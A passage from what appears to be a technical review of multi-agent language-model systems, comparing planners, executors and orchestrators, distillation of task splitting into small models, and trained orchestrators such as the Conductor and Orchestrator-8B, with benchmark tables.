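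The counts behind this are small, with 17 successes from GPT-4.1-mini's plans and 9 from Gemini's own. The paper's confidence intervals don't overlap, but the top of each interval is the observed score, which suggests that the intervals reflect variation between runs and not the choice of tasks. The plan's format also mattered. Zambrano and colleagues tried three other formats: a checklist, a prose description, and pseudocode (an outline that resembles a program). Gemini's own plans did slightly better than GPT-4.1-mini's with pseudocode, and GPT-4.1-mini's plans led by less than two points with the other two formats.

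Averaged over all four formats and all runs, the success rate was 4.1% to 4.2% with Gemini as executor, whichever model wrote the plan, and a little over 2% with the other two executors. Changing the executor could therefore nearly double the success rate, while changing the planner made almost no difference. Zambrano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1-mini is better suited to planning and Gemini to execution, but their results support the claim about Gemini much better than the claim about GPT-4.1-mini.

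These three models were fairly close in overall strength, so we can learn little from the experiment about a truly weak planner such as Qwen3-1.7B. The planner also worked from a screenshot of the first page, which doesn't show what is behind the menus, and a better model can't do much about that. The researchers credit planning with every success, because no model had solved these tasks without it. However, the number of unsolved tasks was still falling as they added runs, from 188 after one run of each model to 158 after five, so a few more attempts without a plan would probably have solved some of them too.

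Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found in *HTAA* that a strong executor can make up for a small planner. Their system groups related tools, such as several kinds of map search, and puts a language model in charge of each group. The planner hands a whole subtask to one of these "agent tools" and receives a short summary. The researchers tested Qwen3 planners with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Results improved with larger planners, but they also improved when the planner stayed the same and its tools ran on a larger model. A small planner with stronger tools could match larger planners.

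How far a strong executor can make up for a weak planner depends on the task. In two tests, GPT-5.2 ran the agent tools while either Qwen3-8B or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the planning. The first test used real cases from a Chinese ride-hailing company, in which the system must check whether a place on the map still exists and has the right details. Qwen3-8B got 33.8% of these cases right, almost level with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 35.1%. The second test used simulated tasks that need about nine rounds of tool calls, and Qwen3-8B scored only 39.0% on it, compared with 71.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

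On the map test, the agent tools raised Qwen3-8B's score by only 1.5 points, from 32.3% with ordinary tools, so they don't explain how this weak planner nearly tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude gained 13 points from the same tools, starting from 21.9%. An 8B planner trained on examples of this work scored 53.9%, well above both, so familiarity with the task mattered more here than general strength. All these results come from single runs, without error bars.

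### Teams made only of weaker models

If dividing the work helps enough, a developer may not need a strong model in either role. Two of these studies compared a model working alone with a team in which the same model filled every agent role. The table shows, in percent, exact-match scores for the search questions and success rates for the web tasks, which here include Coursera.

| Test | Model | Alone | In a team |
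|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Qwen3-1.7B | 20.2 | 27.9 |
| Search questions | Qwen3-14B | 27.9 | 36.6 |
| Search questions | Qwen3-32B | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| Search questions | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.2 | 41.8 |
| Web tasks | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3 | 44.7 |
| Web tasks | GPT-4o | 20.4 | 47.3 |
| Web tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0 | 43.6 |

On the search questions, a team of Qwen3-14B models came within a point of DeepSeek-V4-Flash working alone, a model about 20 times larger, but was five points behind a team of DeepSeek-V4-Flash models. The weaker models therefore came close to the stronger one only when it worked alone.

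Qwen3-32B wrote the final answers for every team, even the smallest. A single agent did the whole job, including the answer, in one running text. Some of Qwen3-1.7B's improvement may therefore come from having a much larger model write the answers. The fairest comparison is between the Qwen3-32B team and the single Qwen3-32B agent, since the same model does everything in both, and there the team scored 5.5 points higher. This is probably because the planner reads only short reports instead of every retrieved document, so the question and the plan aren't buried in pages of text.

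The web results are more favourable to weak teams. The Qwen2.5-VL-7B team beat both larger models working alone by a wide margin, scored about the same as the Gemini 2.5 Pro team, and scored slightly below the GPT-4o team. Most of the improvement came from separating the planner and actor. Without the memory manager, the 7B team still scored 40.6%, compared with Gemini's 40.7%.

One Amazon task described by Wu, Zhu and colleagues suggests why separating the roles more than tripled a small model's success. The single model kept typing new search queries until it reached the limit of 15 steps. In the team, the planner told the actor to use the site's price filter, and they soon finished the task. Repetition does a lot of harm under such a strict limit, and the single model might have recovered with more steps. The large models also worked under deliberately plain conditions, with screenshots,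 a list of page elements and simple prompts. The researchers note that systems with more supporting software score much higher on these websites. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the same division of roles raised Qwen3-VL-8B only from 18.1% to 22.1%.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that the capacity of the orchestrator mattered more than the size of the sub-agents. It used Qwen models on tasks like those in GAIA, a test of general assistants. One orchestrator directed a few specialised sub-agents, which could communicate only in limited ways. The abstract reports that these small teams consistently outperformed much larger single agents, even when the larger agents could use the tools directly. The conclusion is slightly more cautious, stating that small teams can match or exceed the larger agents.

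The researchers also varied which role reasoned at length before acting. Reasoning helped most in the orchestrator, where it improved how tasks were split and completed. In the sub-agents, it helped little or made results worse. Too much reasoning sometimes led to repeated, unproductive tool calls or to answers that strayed from the task. This fits the 8B search model that kept re-planning its sub-queries, and it suggests that an executor can do worse by thinking too broadly about a narrow job. But the comparison is again between small teams and large single agents. It supports the claim that a good team can make up for a difference in size, but it doesn't show that weak models divide work as well as strong ones do.

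### Is planning really the bottleneck?

Cai and colleagues and Wu, Zhu and colleagues both conclude that planning limits these systems. But the planner in the search system splits the task, reads the reports and decides when to stop. The planner in the web system makes a new decision at every step, so it also helps carry out the task throughout. Calling all of this "decomposition" attributes the effects of the planner's other work to splitting the task.

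Some of the failures do come from these other duties. In one web task, the planner had to find a surge protector on Amazon that met certain conditions. The actor clicked through to the wrong page, and the planner kept giving it the same subgoal instead of finding a way back. The planner may have split the task well, but it couldn't detect the mistake and respond to it.

Zambrano and colleagues found similar trouble in agents that rewrote their own plan at each step. One agent had to reduce a product's price by 10%. It entered the right price but didn't save it, then took off another 10% and kept cutting until it ran out of actions. Another wrongly assumed it had already clicked the button for walking directions and spent its remaining turns waiting for the result. A stronger model would probably keep better track of its progress, and in an interleaved system that improvement would look like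 better planning.

In the experiment with static plans, the planner didn't have these duties, and the choice of planner hardly mattered. This is consistent with the idea that much of a strong planner's value lies in following the work and correcting it. It can't settle the matter, because the models were so close in strength and the plans were based on one screenshot. Liu and colleagues also used separately written plans in their experiment on competition mathematics, and tested a much wider range of models. Replacing the smallest planner with the largest helped, but replacing the executor helped far more. The 2024 swaps of GPT-3.5 and Vicuna also showed a larger gain from a stronger executor on arithmetic.

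Scoring the stages separately can help show where a system goes wrong. *OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) presents such a test for managing energy use in buildings. It pairs orchestrators and specialist agents in 25 combinations, compares each run with an expected one, and gives separate scores for the plan, the agents chosen, the tools chosen and the values entered into those tools. This works when the experimenters know in advance what a good run looks like, but it can mark down a sensible plan that they didn't think of.

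The results also depend on how much work each subtask contains. In the search system, the planner is prompted to ask for about one fact at a time and never to pass on the original question. This leaves the executor little to get wrong, so a larger executor can't add much. In the static web experiment, the executor might have to take 30 actions on pages that the planner has never seen, and on the mathematics problems it has to do the mathematics itself. In both cases, the executor gained more from a stronger model than the planner did.

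The developer partly chooses where this boundary lies. For example, the planner could give the executor "Who was Hugh Montgomerie's paternal grandmother?" as a single subtask, which would leave the executor to work out the family relationships. If the planner is weak, larger subtasks and a stronger executor may work better, provided that the executor also receives the original question and can work out the missing steps itself.

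## Can a small model learn to split tasks from a larger one's examples?

A developer with a weak planner can also try distillation, with a larger model as the teacher and the planner as the student. To teach only splitting, the teacher writes subquestions for thousands of problems without answering them, and the student learns to write the same subquestions for those problems.

Wu and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and Vicuna-13B as the student. Training adjusted the student to reduce the loss

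L = −Σ log p(sₜ | Q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁),

where Q is the problem, sₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's subquestions, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The loss is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. It doesn't measure whether the subquestions help anyone solve the problem.

For problems with known answers, the researchers could add a check of that kind. They had GPT-3.5 solve each problem using its own subquestions and dropped the examples that led to a wrong answer. The check is rough, because the final answer also depends on the executor.

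They also trained Vicuna as an executor on GPT-3.5's answers to the subquestions and the whole problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GSM8K and, for DROP, a score with partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference.

| Planner | Executor | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.13 | 55.73 |
| Untrained Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.93 | 47.13 |
| Distilled Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 67.02 | 55.19 |
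| Distilled Vicuna, screened examples | GPT-3.5 | 67.78 | 57.97 |
| GPT-3.5 | Untrained Vicuna | 28.13 | 21.29 |
| Untrained Vicuna | Untrained Vicuna | 28.51 | 20.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | Distilled Vicuna | 48.98 | 13.37 |

With GPT-3.5 as the executor, the distilled planner did about as well as its teacher. The DROP result is more convincing because untrained Vicuna was 8.6 points behind GPT-3.5 there, and training closed nearly all of that gap. On GSM8K, the gap before training was only 2.2 points. The researchers estimate that the smaller planner cut the cost of planning by over 90%. The executor still cost the same, so the total fell by about 17% on GSM8K and 40% on DROP.

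A better planner hardly helped when Vicuna was the executor. GPT-3.5's splits and Vicuna's own gave almost the same scores, and on DROP both left Vicuna below the 26.68 it scored with no split. Wu and colleagues suggest that Vicuna makes too many errors as an executor to benefit from a better plan. In separate runs on DROP, they replaced untrained Vicuna's splits with those of the screened, distilled planner. The score rose by 6.8 points with Vicuna as executor, 14.6 with GPT-3.5 and 1.6 with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 may have gained most because it could carry out a good split better than Vicuna could and needed one more than GPT-4 did.

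### Was the executor really harder to teach?

Wu and colleagues conclude that splitting is easier to distil than solving. The distilled executor's very low DROP score is weak evidence for this, because it comes mostly from the format of the training examples. The executor learned to answer the subquestions before the main question, and sometimes gave a subquestion's answer as its final answer. When the researchers trained it to give only the final answer, its DROP score rose from 13.37 to 53.17, close to GPT-3.5's 55.73. When they trained it on the dataset's own correct answers, it scored 72.55, far above every pairing in the table, and 72.29 without a plan.

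The same change lowered its GSM8K score from 48.98 to 5.46, presumably because those arithmetic problems need written working. The main results use one format for both datasets, but a developer could choose the better format for each.

On GSM8K, the distilled executor remained 16 points behind GPT-3.5, even though training had raised its score by 21 points, compared with about 4 for training the planner. The planner caught up with its teacher partly because it was only slightly behind before training.

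### How much planning did the student learn?

GPT-3.5 scored 20.32% on GSM8K when it answered without a separate split. That is surprisingly low, since text-davinci-003 scored 56.4% when Wang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. GPT-3.5 probably wrote out little or no working in this baseline, so most of the jump to 65% may come from writing out steps of any kind. This doesn't affect the comparison between planners, but it means the study can't show whether a separate split beats ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

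Part of what the student learned may have been what kind of subquestion the task called for. On a sample of GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 scored 57.0% with untrained Vicuna's splits and 66.5% with the distilled planner's. Adding one example of a split to untrained Vicuna's prompt raised the score to 61.5%, closing almost half the gap. With GPT-4 as the executor, adding one example raised the score with untrained Vicuna's splits to 91.5%, the same as with the distilled planner's.

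Another small model, Mistral-7B, seemed to split questions well even without learning from a larger model. On Bamboogle's two-part questions, GPT-3.5 scored 56.8% with splits from Mistral-7B before distillation and 54.4% with its own. With splits from Mistral-7B after distillation, GPT-3.5 scored 55.2%, or 60.0% with screening. One question is worth 0.8 points on this test, so the differences could easily be chance.

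The limit of three subquestions keeps the splits short in all these tests. Wu and colleagues chose it after trying other limits on a sample of DROP, where a limit of three gave 50.0% exact matches, two gave 46.9%, four gave 46.4% and no limit gave 45.7%. Three subquestions suit a question about a single passage, but a planner that writes so few rarely has to keep track of which subtasks depend on which. The results therefore can't show whether a student can learn to track those dependencies.

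The researchers also tested each planner on the other dataset and concluded that distilled splitting transfers well. They compared the distilled planner with its teacher, but comparing it with untrained Vicuna better shows what training added. Training on DROP made almost no difference on GSM8K, where the planner scored 63.15 and untrained Vicuna scored 62.93. Training on GSM8K helped on DROP, where the planner scored 51.05, closing a little under half of the gap between untrained Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The distilled executors transferred far worse, scoring 7.98 on DROP and 11.30 on GSM8K, well below untrained Vicuna.

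### Easy to copy, hard to acquire

Wu and colleagues hypothesize that splitting is "easy to distill but difficult to acquire", which would explain why a small model can copy the skill quickly but didn't learn it in its original training. They think a large model develops the skill by training on huge amounts of text, and a small model can then learn it from a modest number of examples because the skill is abstract and contains few facts. They compare this to learning a physics theorem in class, which is much easier than discovering it from observations.

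If they are right, a weak planner may have learned to split tasks from a stronger model that is no longer part of the system. A group of weak models could then run without a strong model, but training the planner would have required one.

One result fits the idea that splitting and solving are separate skills. After Vicuna was trained as a planner, the share of GSM8K problems it solved as an executor fell from 28% to 6%, although its splits helped GPT-3.5 solve 68%. The drop may have happened partly because Vicuna had learned to respond to every problem with questions.

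*Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the claim that small models struggle to learn the skill alone. The study trained no models. A planner wrote a guideline of one or two sentences, and an executor received it along with the original problem. The table shows percentage accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems.

| Planner | Llama-1B executor | Llama-3B executor | GPT-4o-mini executor |
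|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 42.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama-1B | 23.2 | 32.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3B | 26.0 | 37.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.4 | 53.0 | 76.2 |

This experiment includes the no-plan baseline that several earlier swaps lacked, and it shows that a bad plan can be worse than none. Even GPT-4o-mini, which could have ignored the guideline, scored three or four points lower with one written by a small Llama model than with none. But these guidelines contain a lot of mathematics. For a problem about sharing coins between bags, the guideline stated that 7x + 53 must be divisible by 8, which is most of the solution. A small model that is bad at mathematics will therefore write bad guidelines even if it can split a task.

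When Llama-1B wrote a simpler plan, stating only the goal of the problem, its own accuracy rose from 25.2% to 30.2%. Lee and colleagues use such goals in their system, COPE. A small model first writes goals and tries the problem several times. If its answers differ too much, a large model writes a guideline for it, and if they still differ too much, the large model solves the problem. With a small model of 2.4 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the large one, COPE scored 75.8%, about the same as GPT-4o alone (75.2%), at 45% lower cost. The large model supplies plans for the small one to carry out, the reverse of Wu and colleagues' arrangement.

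The other half of the hypothesis, that splitting is easy to copy, may not hold for very small models. Tarasov and Shridhar (2024), in *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models*, collected 22,419 sets of subquestions from ChatGPT for GSM8K's training problems. They trained three models on these sets, the largest being GPT-2 medium, with 345 million parameters. When ChatGPT answered the subquestions, it got 53.8% of problems right with GPT-2 medium's splits and 68.2% with its own. Removing sets that had led to wrong answers from the training data raised GPT-2 medium's result to 57.6%. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed collection of scored examples, did no better than plain copying, at about 54%.

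GPT-2 medium is nearly 40 times smaller than Vicuna-13B and several years older than ChatGPT, so the study can't establish a minimum size for a planner. But it shows that thousands of good examples aren't always enough to teach a small model to split tasks well. It also casts some doubt on the idea that a weak executor can't benefit from a better split. With Mistral-7B as the executor, ChatGPT's splits scored about 15 points higher than GPT-2 medium's, a larger gap than when ChatGPT was the executor. The gap may have been smaller with ChatGPT because it was better at solving problems despite a poor split.

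### Showing the planner a first attempt

In Wu and colleagues' method, the planner gets no information about the executor. *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning* (Juneja, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, DaSLaM, that gives the planner the executor's first attempt at the whole problem. The planner, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, uses that attempt to write subquestions. The executor answers these one at a time and then tries the original problem again.

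The small model first trained on subquestions that text-davinci-003 had written for 7,000 problems. A second stage rewarded it, partly for leading the executor to the right answer. Text-davinci-003 was also the main executor, so the small model was guiding the model that had taught it. When text-davinci-003 wrote the examples, its prompt included each problem's worked solution, so it only had to turn the steps into questions. The small model was therefore learning partly from whoever wrote the solutions, which weakens the idea that its skill must come from a stronger model.

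The table compares DaSLaM with a version whose planner doesn't see the first attempt. The MATH column is a simple average over seven topics. The JEEBench column averages eight groups of physics and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Method | MATH | AQuA | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, no planner | 19.3 | 41.6 | 13.8 |
| Text-davinci-003 prompted to plan | 21.5 | 45.4 | |
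| DaSLaM without the first attempt | 23.3 | 53.2 | 13.1 |
| DaSLaM | 27.0 | 54.5 | 23.7 |

On AQuA, most of the gain came from the trained planner alone. On the exam questions, which are harder and weren't part of the training, the planner helped only once it could see the first attempt. Some of the question groups are very small (the percentages for one physics group are consistent with 27 questions), but the average difference is large.

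A first attempt shows where the executor is likely to go wrong, so a planner that reads it is also partly reviewing the executor's work. In one case, the executor had confused a with a², and the planner included a subquestion asking directly for the value of a. The executor also gets a second try, which could help even without a planner. But a prompting method that gave the executor its earlier answer as a hint scored below chain-of-thought on most MATH topics, so a second try alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

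DaSLaM's planner did badly outside mathematics and physics. *LM²* (Juneja, Dutta and Chakraborty, 2024), which presents a successor to DaSLaM, reports that the older planner lowered the score on multiple-choice chemistry questions from 40.0% to 14.6% and left the score on medical questions unchanged at about 50%. The new planner first lists the concepts a problem requires, then writes one subquestion at a time, and a third model checks each answer. This system scored 53.3% on the chemistry questions and 57.1% on the medical ones, and beat DaSLaM by about 8 points on MATH.

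Removing the list of concepts lowered the chemistry scores by 17.5 points on average and the mathematics scores by 6. A planner for chemistry therefore seems to need some knowledge of the subject, which doesn't fit well with the view that splitting tasks is mostly an abstract skill. GPT-4 wrote the new planner's training examples, so part of the improvement may also come from a better teacher.

### Longer tasks

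Small planners would be especially useful in machines that can't hold a large model. *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (2025) notes that robots that plan with language models have usually relied on models with over 100 billion parameters, which run off the robot, so the robot needs a good network connection. Researchers typically train a smaller planner on plans that a large model has written for a set of instructions.

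That recipe can fail on tasks such as operating a website. Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-and-Act*, found that a teacher that had never used a site often wrote plans that didn't match how the site worked. So they collected records of successful runs and had GPT-4o infer a plan from the actions, noting which actions belonged to which step. GPT-4o then wrote 10,000 more tasks and plans modelled on these, then 5,000 more for the kinds of task the planner was failing.

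The table shows success rates, in percent, on 165 web tasks. The planner and executor are both Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Starting with the fourth, each row adds something to the row above.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85 | 36.97 |
| Untrained | 14.21 | 23.63 |
| Trained on 1,113 plans | 22.42 | 20.60 |
| Plans from newly collected runs | 24.24 | 30.30 |
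| 10,000 generated plans | 27.10 | 39.40 |
| 5,000 plans aimed at failures | 29.63 | 43.63 |
| New plan after every action | 44.24 | 53.94 |

A planner can learn from examples here too, but it needs many more of them than the hypothesis suggests. With 1,113 plans, the planner fitted its training tasks too closely, and the trained executor did much better with no planner at all. The planner helped only once it had trained on the 10,000 generated plans. Even then, the largest single gain came from having it write a new plan after every action, which it had extra training to do. A static split of the kind Wu and colleagues distilled would not have produced that gain.

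These are large models, but smaller ones learned from the same data. When all of them also wrote out their reasoning, the system built on an 8-billion-parameter model completed 53.33% of the tasks and the one built on a 70-billion model completed 57.58%, a difference of seven tasks. On WebVoyager, which tests models on live websites and has no training tasks, the 8-billion model scored 58.08% and a 32-billion reasoning model scored 81.36%. The smaller model may depend more on having seen similar tasks, although a weaker executor could also explain the gap.

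GPT-4o completed only 13.9% of the 165 tasks in an earlier test, so the student's skill can't have come from GPT-4o alone. Much of it must have come from the successful runs, just as DaSLaM's planner benefited from worked solutions. For long tasks, examples of successful runs may matter more than a teacher that plans well unaided.

The choice of examples also needs more care. *PLAN-TUNING* (2025) reports that its method for teaching small models to plan and solve mathematics problems raised accuracy by about 7% on average, but that mixing plans from different sources made results worse. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) screens plans more strictly than Wu and colleagues did. A strong and a weak executor each try a task with and without the plan, and the researchers discard any plan that makes either of them do worse. This removes plans that suit only one kind of executor.

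A student that learns only to match good examples may not learn to propose the most useful subtasks. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) studies systems that write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The planner proposes an intermediate result, and a second model, the executor, looks for code that produces it. Planners trained only to imitate reference subgoals matched them more often than planners trained with feedback from the executor, but the executor solved fewer problems when it used the imitating planners' subgoals. In one case, the imitating planner proposed a list of five numbers that agreed with the reference in three places, an error that the training loss penalizes only slightly. The planner trained with feedback proposed a list that the executor could produce, and the executor then solved the whole task.

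## What happens when a small trained model directs stronger ones?

A small planner trained on examples mostly learns to imitate task splits that someone has already written. Outcome-reward training doesn't need those examples, because the reward depends on the final answer. Wu, Zhu and colleagues trained a web agent's planner this way, with executors the same size as the planner. In 2025, several other groups trained small models to direct much stronger workers by writing the subtasks, choosing the workers, or both.

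### Training the Conductor

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI trained Qwen2.5-7B to direct other models. Its workers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. One of the open models counts as two workers because it can run with or without extended reasoning.

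For each problem, the Conductor writes three lists: up to five subtasks, the ID number of the worker assigned to each, and an "access list" that determines whether that worker sees the earlier subtasks and answers. The last worker's answer is the final answer. In one example, Susan buys four $20 tickets at 25% off, Pam buys five at 30% off, and the question is how much more Pam pays. The Conductor asked one worker for Susan's total and another for Pam's, and neither saw the other's answer. A third worker saw both answers and found the difference. The totals are $60 and $70, so the answer is $10. The split is usable, though any of the strong workers could surely have solved the whole problem alone.

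The prompt identifies the workers only by number, so the Conductor has to learn by trial which ones are good at what. Its reward is 0 if software can't read the lists, 0.5 if the lists are readable but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. In each round of training, it writes 64 workflows for the same problem, and each workflow gets a score

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 64 rewards. Suppose all 64 workflows are readable and 16 give the right answer. The mean is then 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the successful workflows more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 64 succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from.

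The training set had only 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. The workers ran 51,200 workflows over 200 rounds of four problems each. Each reward applies to a whole workflow, so we can't tell from it whether a right answer came from a good split, a good choice of workers or luck.

### The Conductor against its own workers

Nielsen and colleagues compared the Conductor with single workers in two ways. In the unconstrained comparison, the workers could reason at length, and each worker's own score is the best the researchers found in their tests or on public leaderboards. In the controlled comparison, each worker could write at most 4,096 tokens per call and used the least extended reasoning its settings allowed. The table gives the Conductor's accuracy on each benchmark, in percent, alongside that of the worker that did best on it.

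| Benchmark | Best worker, unconstrained | Conductor, unconstrained | Best worker, controlled | Conductor, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 99.0 | 99.4 | 85.3 | 89.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 93.5 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 93.1 |
| RLPR (general reasoning) | 42.2 | 44.8 | 39.6 | 42.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest-style programming) | 82.9 | 83.9 | 57.5 | 64.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 90.8 | 93.3 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
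| BigCodeBench (practical programming) | 37.5 | 37.9 | 35.8 | 37.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.8 | 87.5 | 75.3 | 81.3 |

The Conductor scored higher on every benchmark, but its lead in the unconstrained setting is small. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 2.5-point lead there is less than one problem. On average over the seven benchmarks, the Conductor scored 77.3% and GPT-5, the best single worker overall, scored 74.8%. Sending each benchmark to its best worker would have scored 75.8%, so choosing one worker per benchmark can't explain about 1.5 points of the Conductor's lead.

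In the controlled comparison, the Conductor's average lead over the best worker on each benchmark is 6.2 points. Part of this probably comes from dividing the reasoning among several calls, since each call has little room for it. But extra calls alone don't explain the lead. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its own answers over up to five rounds, its average on the first four benchmarks rose only from 64.1% to 64.2%, compared with 72.4% for the Conductor. Switching to a different worker or changing the instructions must have helped. On some problems, though, removing the limits on reasoning would help far more. GPT-5 alone scored 90.8% on AIME when it could reason freely, compared with 66.7% for the Conductor with limited workers.

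These results date from December 2025 and use worker models from earlier that year. The lead in the unconstrained setting was already small on benchmarks such as MATH500, where GPT-5 scored close to the maximum.

After brief extra training with random subsets of workers, the Conductor beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under the controlled limits while directing only the open models, without the strongest workers. Those limits switched off Claude's extended reasoning, so this isn't a comparison with Claude at its best.

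### Same workers, different instructions

Nielsen and colleagues trained a 3B version of the Conductor in the same way. On LiveCodeBench, the two versions learned to send work to the same three strong workers in the same proportions. Both beat the other orchestration methods tested, but the 7B version scored clearly higher than the 3B one. The researchers attribute the gap to the 7B version's better-worded subtasks.

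In one example of a typical fault, the problem asked for the 2,002nd value in a mathematical sequence and said that the final answer should contain no explanation. The 3B version passed this rule on to the first worker and then asked a second worker to verify the result, so the second worker received only an answer, with no reasoning to check. A planner that understood the task better would have applied the rule only to the last step.

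This suggests that a small model can learn to choose workers more easily than to write good instructions for them. However, the researchers base this explanation on reading examples and don't report how often such faults occurred. The example also has little to do with dividing a problem, because both workers dealt with the whole problem and the fault lay in what one could pass to the other.

### Directing models one call at a time

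Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained an orchestrator that plans as it goes, whereas the Conductor writes a static plan. The researchers, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, started from Qwen3-8B and called the trained model Orchestrator-8B. It can take up to 50 turns on a task, calling a tool or another model and reading the result before deciding what to do next. Its options include web search, a code interpreter, models specialised in mathematics or programming, and general models such as GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

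A run that fails the task earns no reward. A successful run can earn more for low cost, speed and use of tools the user prefers, weighted by the user's priorities. The researchers also varied the available tools and their prices during training, so the model couldn't succeed by learning one fixed routine.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Orchestrator-8B scored 37.1%. GPT-5 scored 35.1% with search and a code interpreter but no other models to call. Orchestrator-8B also led 76.3% to 74.0% on FRAMES, where each question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. The average cost per task across these two tests was 9.2 cents with Orchestrator-8B and 30.2 cents with GPT-5. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, Orchestrator-8B scored 80.2% and GPT-5 scored 77.7%. OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5 on that test, a result that Su and colleagues couldn't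 fully reproduce. The comparison dates from November 2025, about three months after GPT-5's release, and the lead might not hold against later models.

Su and colleagues also gave untrained models the same set of tools and models and prompted them to orchestrate. The table shows their percentage scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The cost is an average over the exam and FRAMES, and the number of GPT-5 calls is an average over all three tests.

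| Model | With basic tools only | Directing other models | Cost per task when directing (cents) | GPT-5 calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 6.8 | 25.8 | 25.6 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.0 | 32.8 | 29.7 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8 | 34.6 | 52.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 2.7 |
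| Orchestrator-8B | | 37.1 | 9.2 | 1.6 |

Qwen3-8B improved by almost 26 points without training, mainly because it could call GPT-5, which received half of its calls. In a separate trial, it passed 73% of 300 exam questions to GPT-5, despite an instruction in the prompt to keep costs low. The untrained models that called GPT-5 at least five times per task all did better than those that called it less often.

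GPT-5 did much worse as an orchestrator than it did with basic tools, because it relied mostly on the weaker GPT-5-mini. The untrained 8B model therefore beat GPT-5 in this role largely by handing the work to GPT-5. That choice was sensible, but it is little evidence that the smaller model is better at splitting hard questions.

Training added another 6.5 points to Qwen3-8B's score while cutting its cost by two thirds and its GPT-5 calls from 6.0 to 1.6 per task. Heavier use of GPT-5 therefore can't explain the improvement. The trained model, Orchestrator-8B, may have learned to delegate smaller pieces of work or to send cheaper models the questions they can answer. Su and colleagues report no experiment that distinguishes between these explanations.

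The result still depends heavily on which workers are available. With a different set of models that didn't include GPT-5, the strongest worker, Orchestrator-8B's exam score fell to 22.0%. It still scored higher than every untrained orchestrator given the same set, including Claude Opus 4.1 at 17.8%, so its training carried over to some extent.

### One program for many problems

*Weak-for-Strong* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2025), published some months before these two systems, used a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write software that calls a stronger model. The small model designs one workflow for each benchmark, as a Python program that handles every problem in it, rather than planning each problem separately.

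The small model develops the program over ten rounds. In each round, software runs the latest version on validation problems, which have known answers and are separate from the final test. The small model sees the program's score and some of its wrong answers, then writes a new version. During training, the small model received a reward of 1 if the new program beat every earlier one, 0.5 if it beat only the one just before it, and 0 otherwise. Training took about one hour on a single graphics chip.

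The table gives the average score over seven benchmarks when GPT-4o-mini carried out the calls. AFlow is an existing method that uses GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the 7B one, to design the workflow.

| Workflow designer | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, using AFlow | 66.9 |
| Untrained 7B model, using Nie and colleagues' method | 69.1 |
| Trained 7B model, using Nie and colleagues' method | 74.3 |

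The untrained 7B model already did slightly better than GPT-4o, so the procedure for revising programs must matter as well as the designer. For a fairer comparison, Nie and colleagues used an untrained GPT-4o as the designer in the same procedure on two sets of school mathematics problems, and the trained 7B model still produced better programs. They plot these results over the rounds of revision but give no table of scores. The comparison suggests that a small model with relevant training can do this job better than a stronger one without it, but an equally well-trained GPT-4o might do better still.

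Most of the programs printed in the paper don't split the problem. For difficult reading questions, the program asks for five complete answers and has the model choose the one that appears most often. For competition mathematics, the program also asks for five answers but counts the votes itself. For short programming tasks, it requests three solutions and returns one that passes the available tests. All three methods use repeated attempts, like the voting that helped a small model complete a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi.

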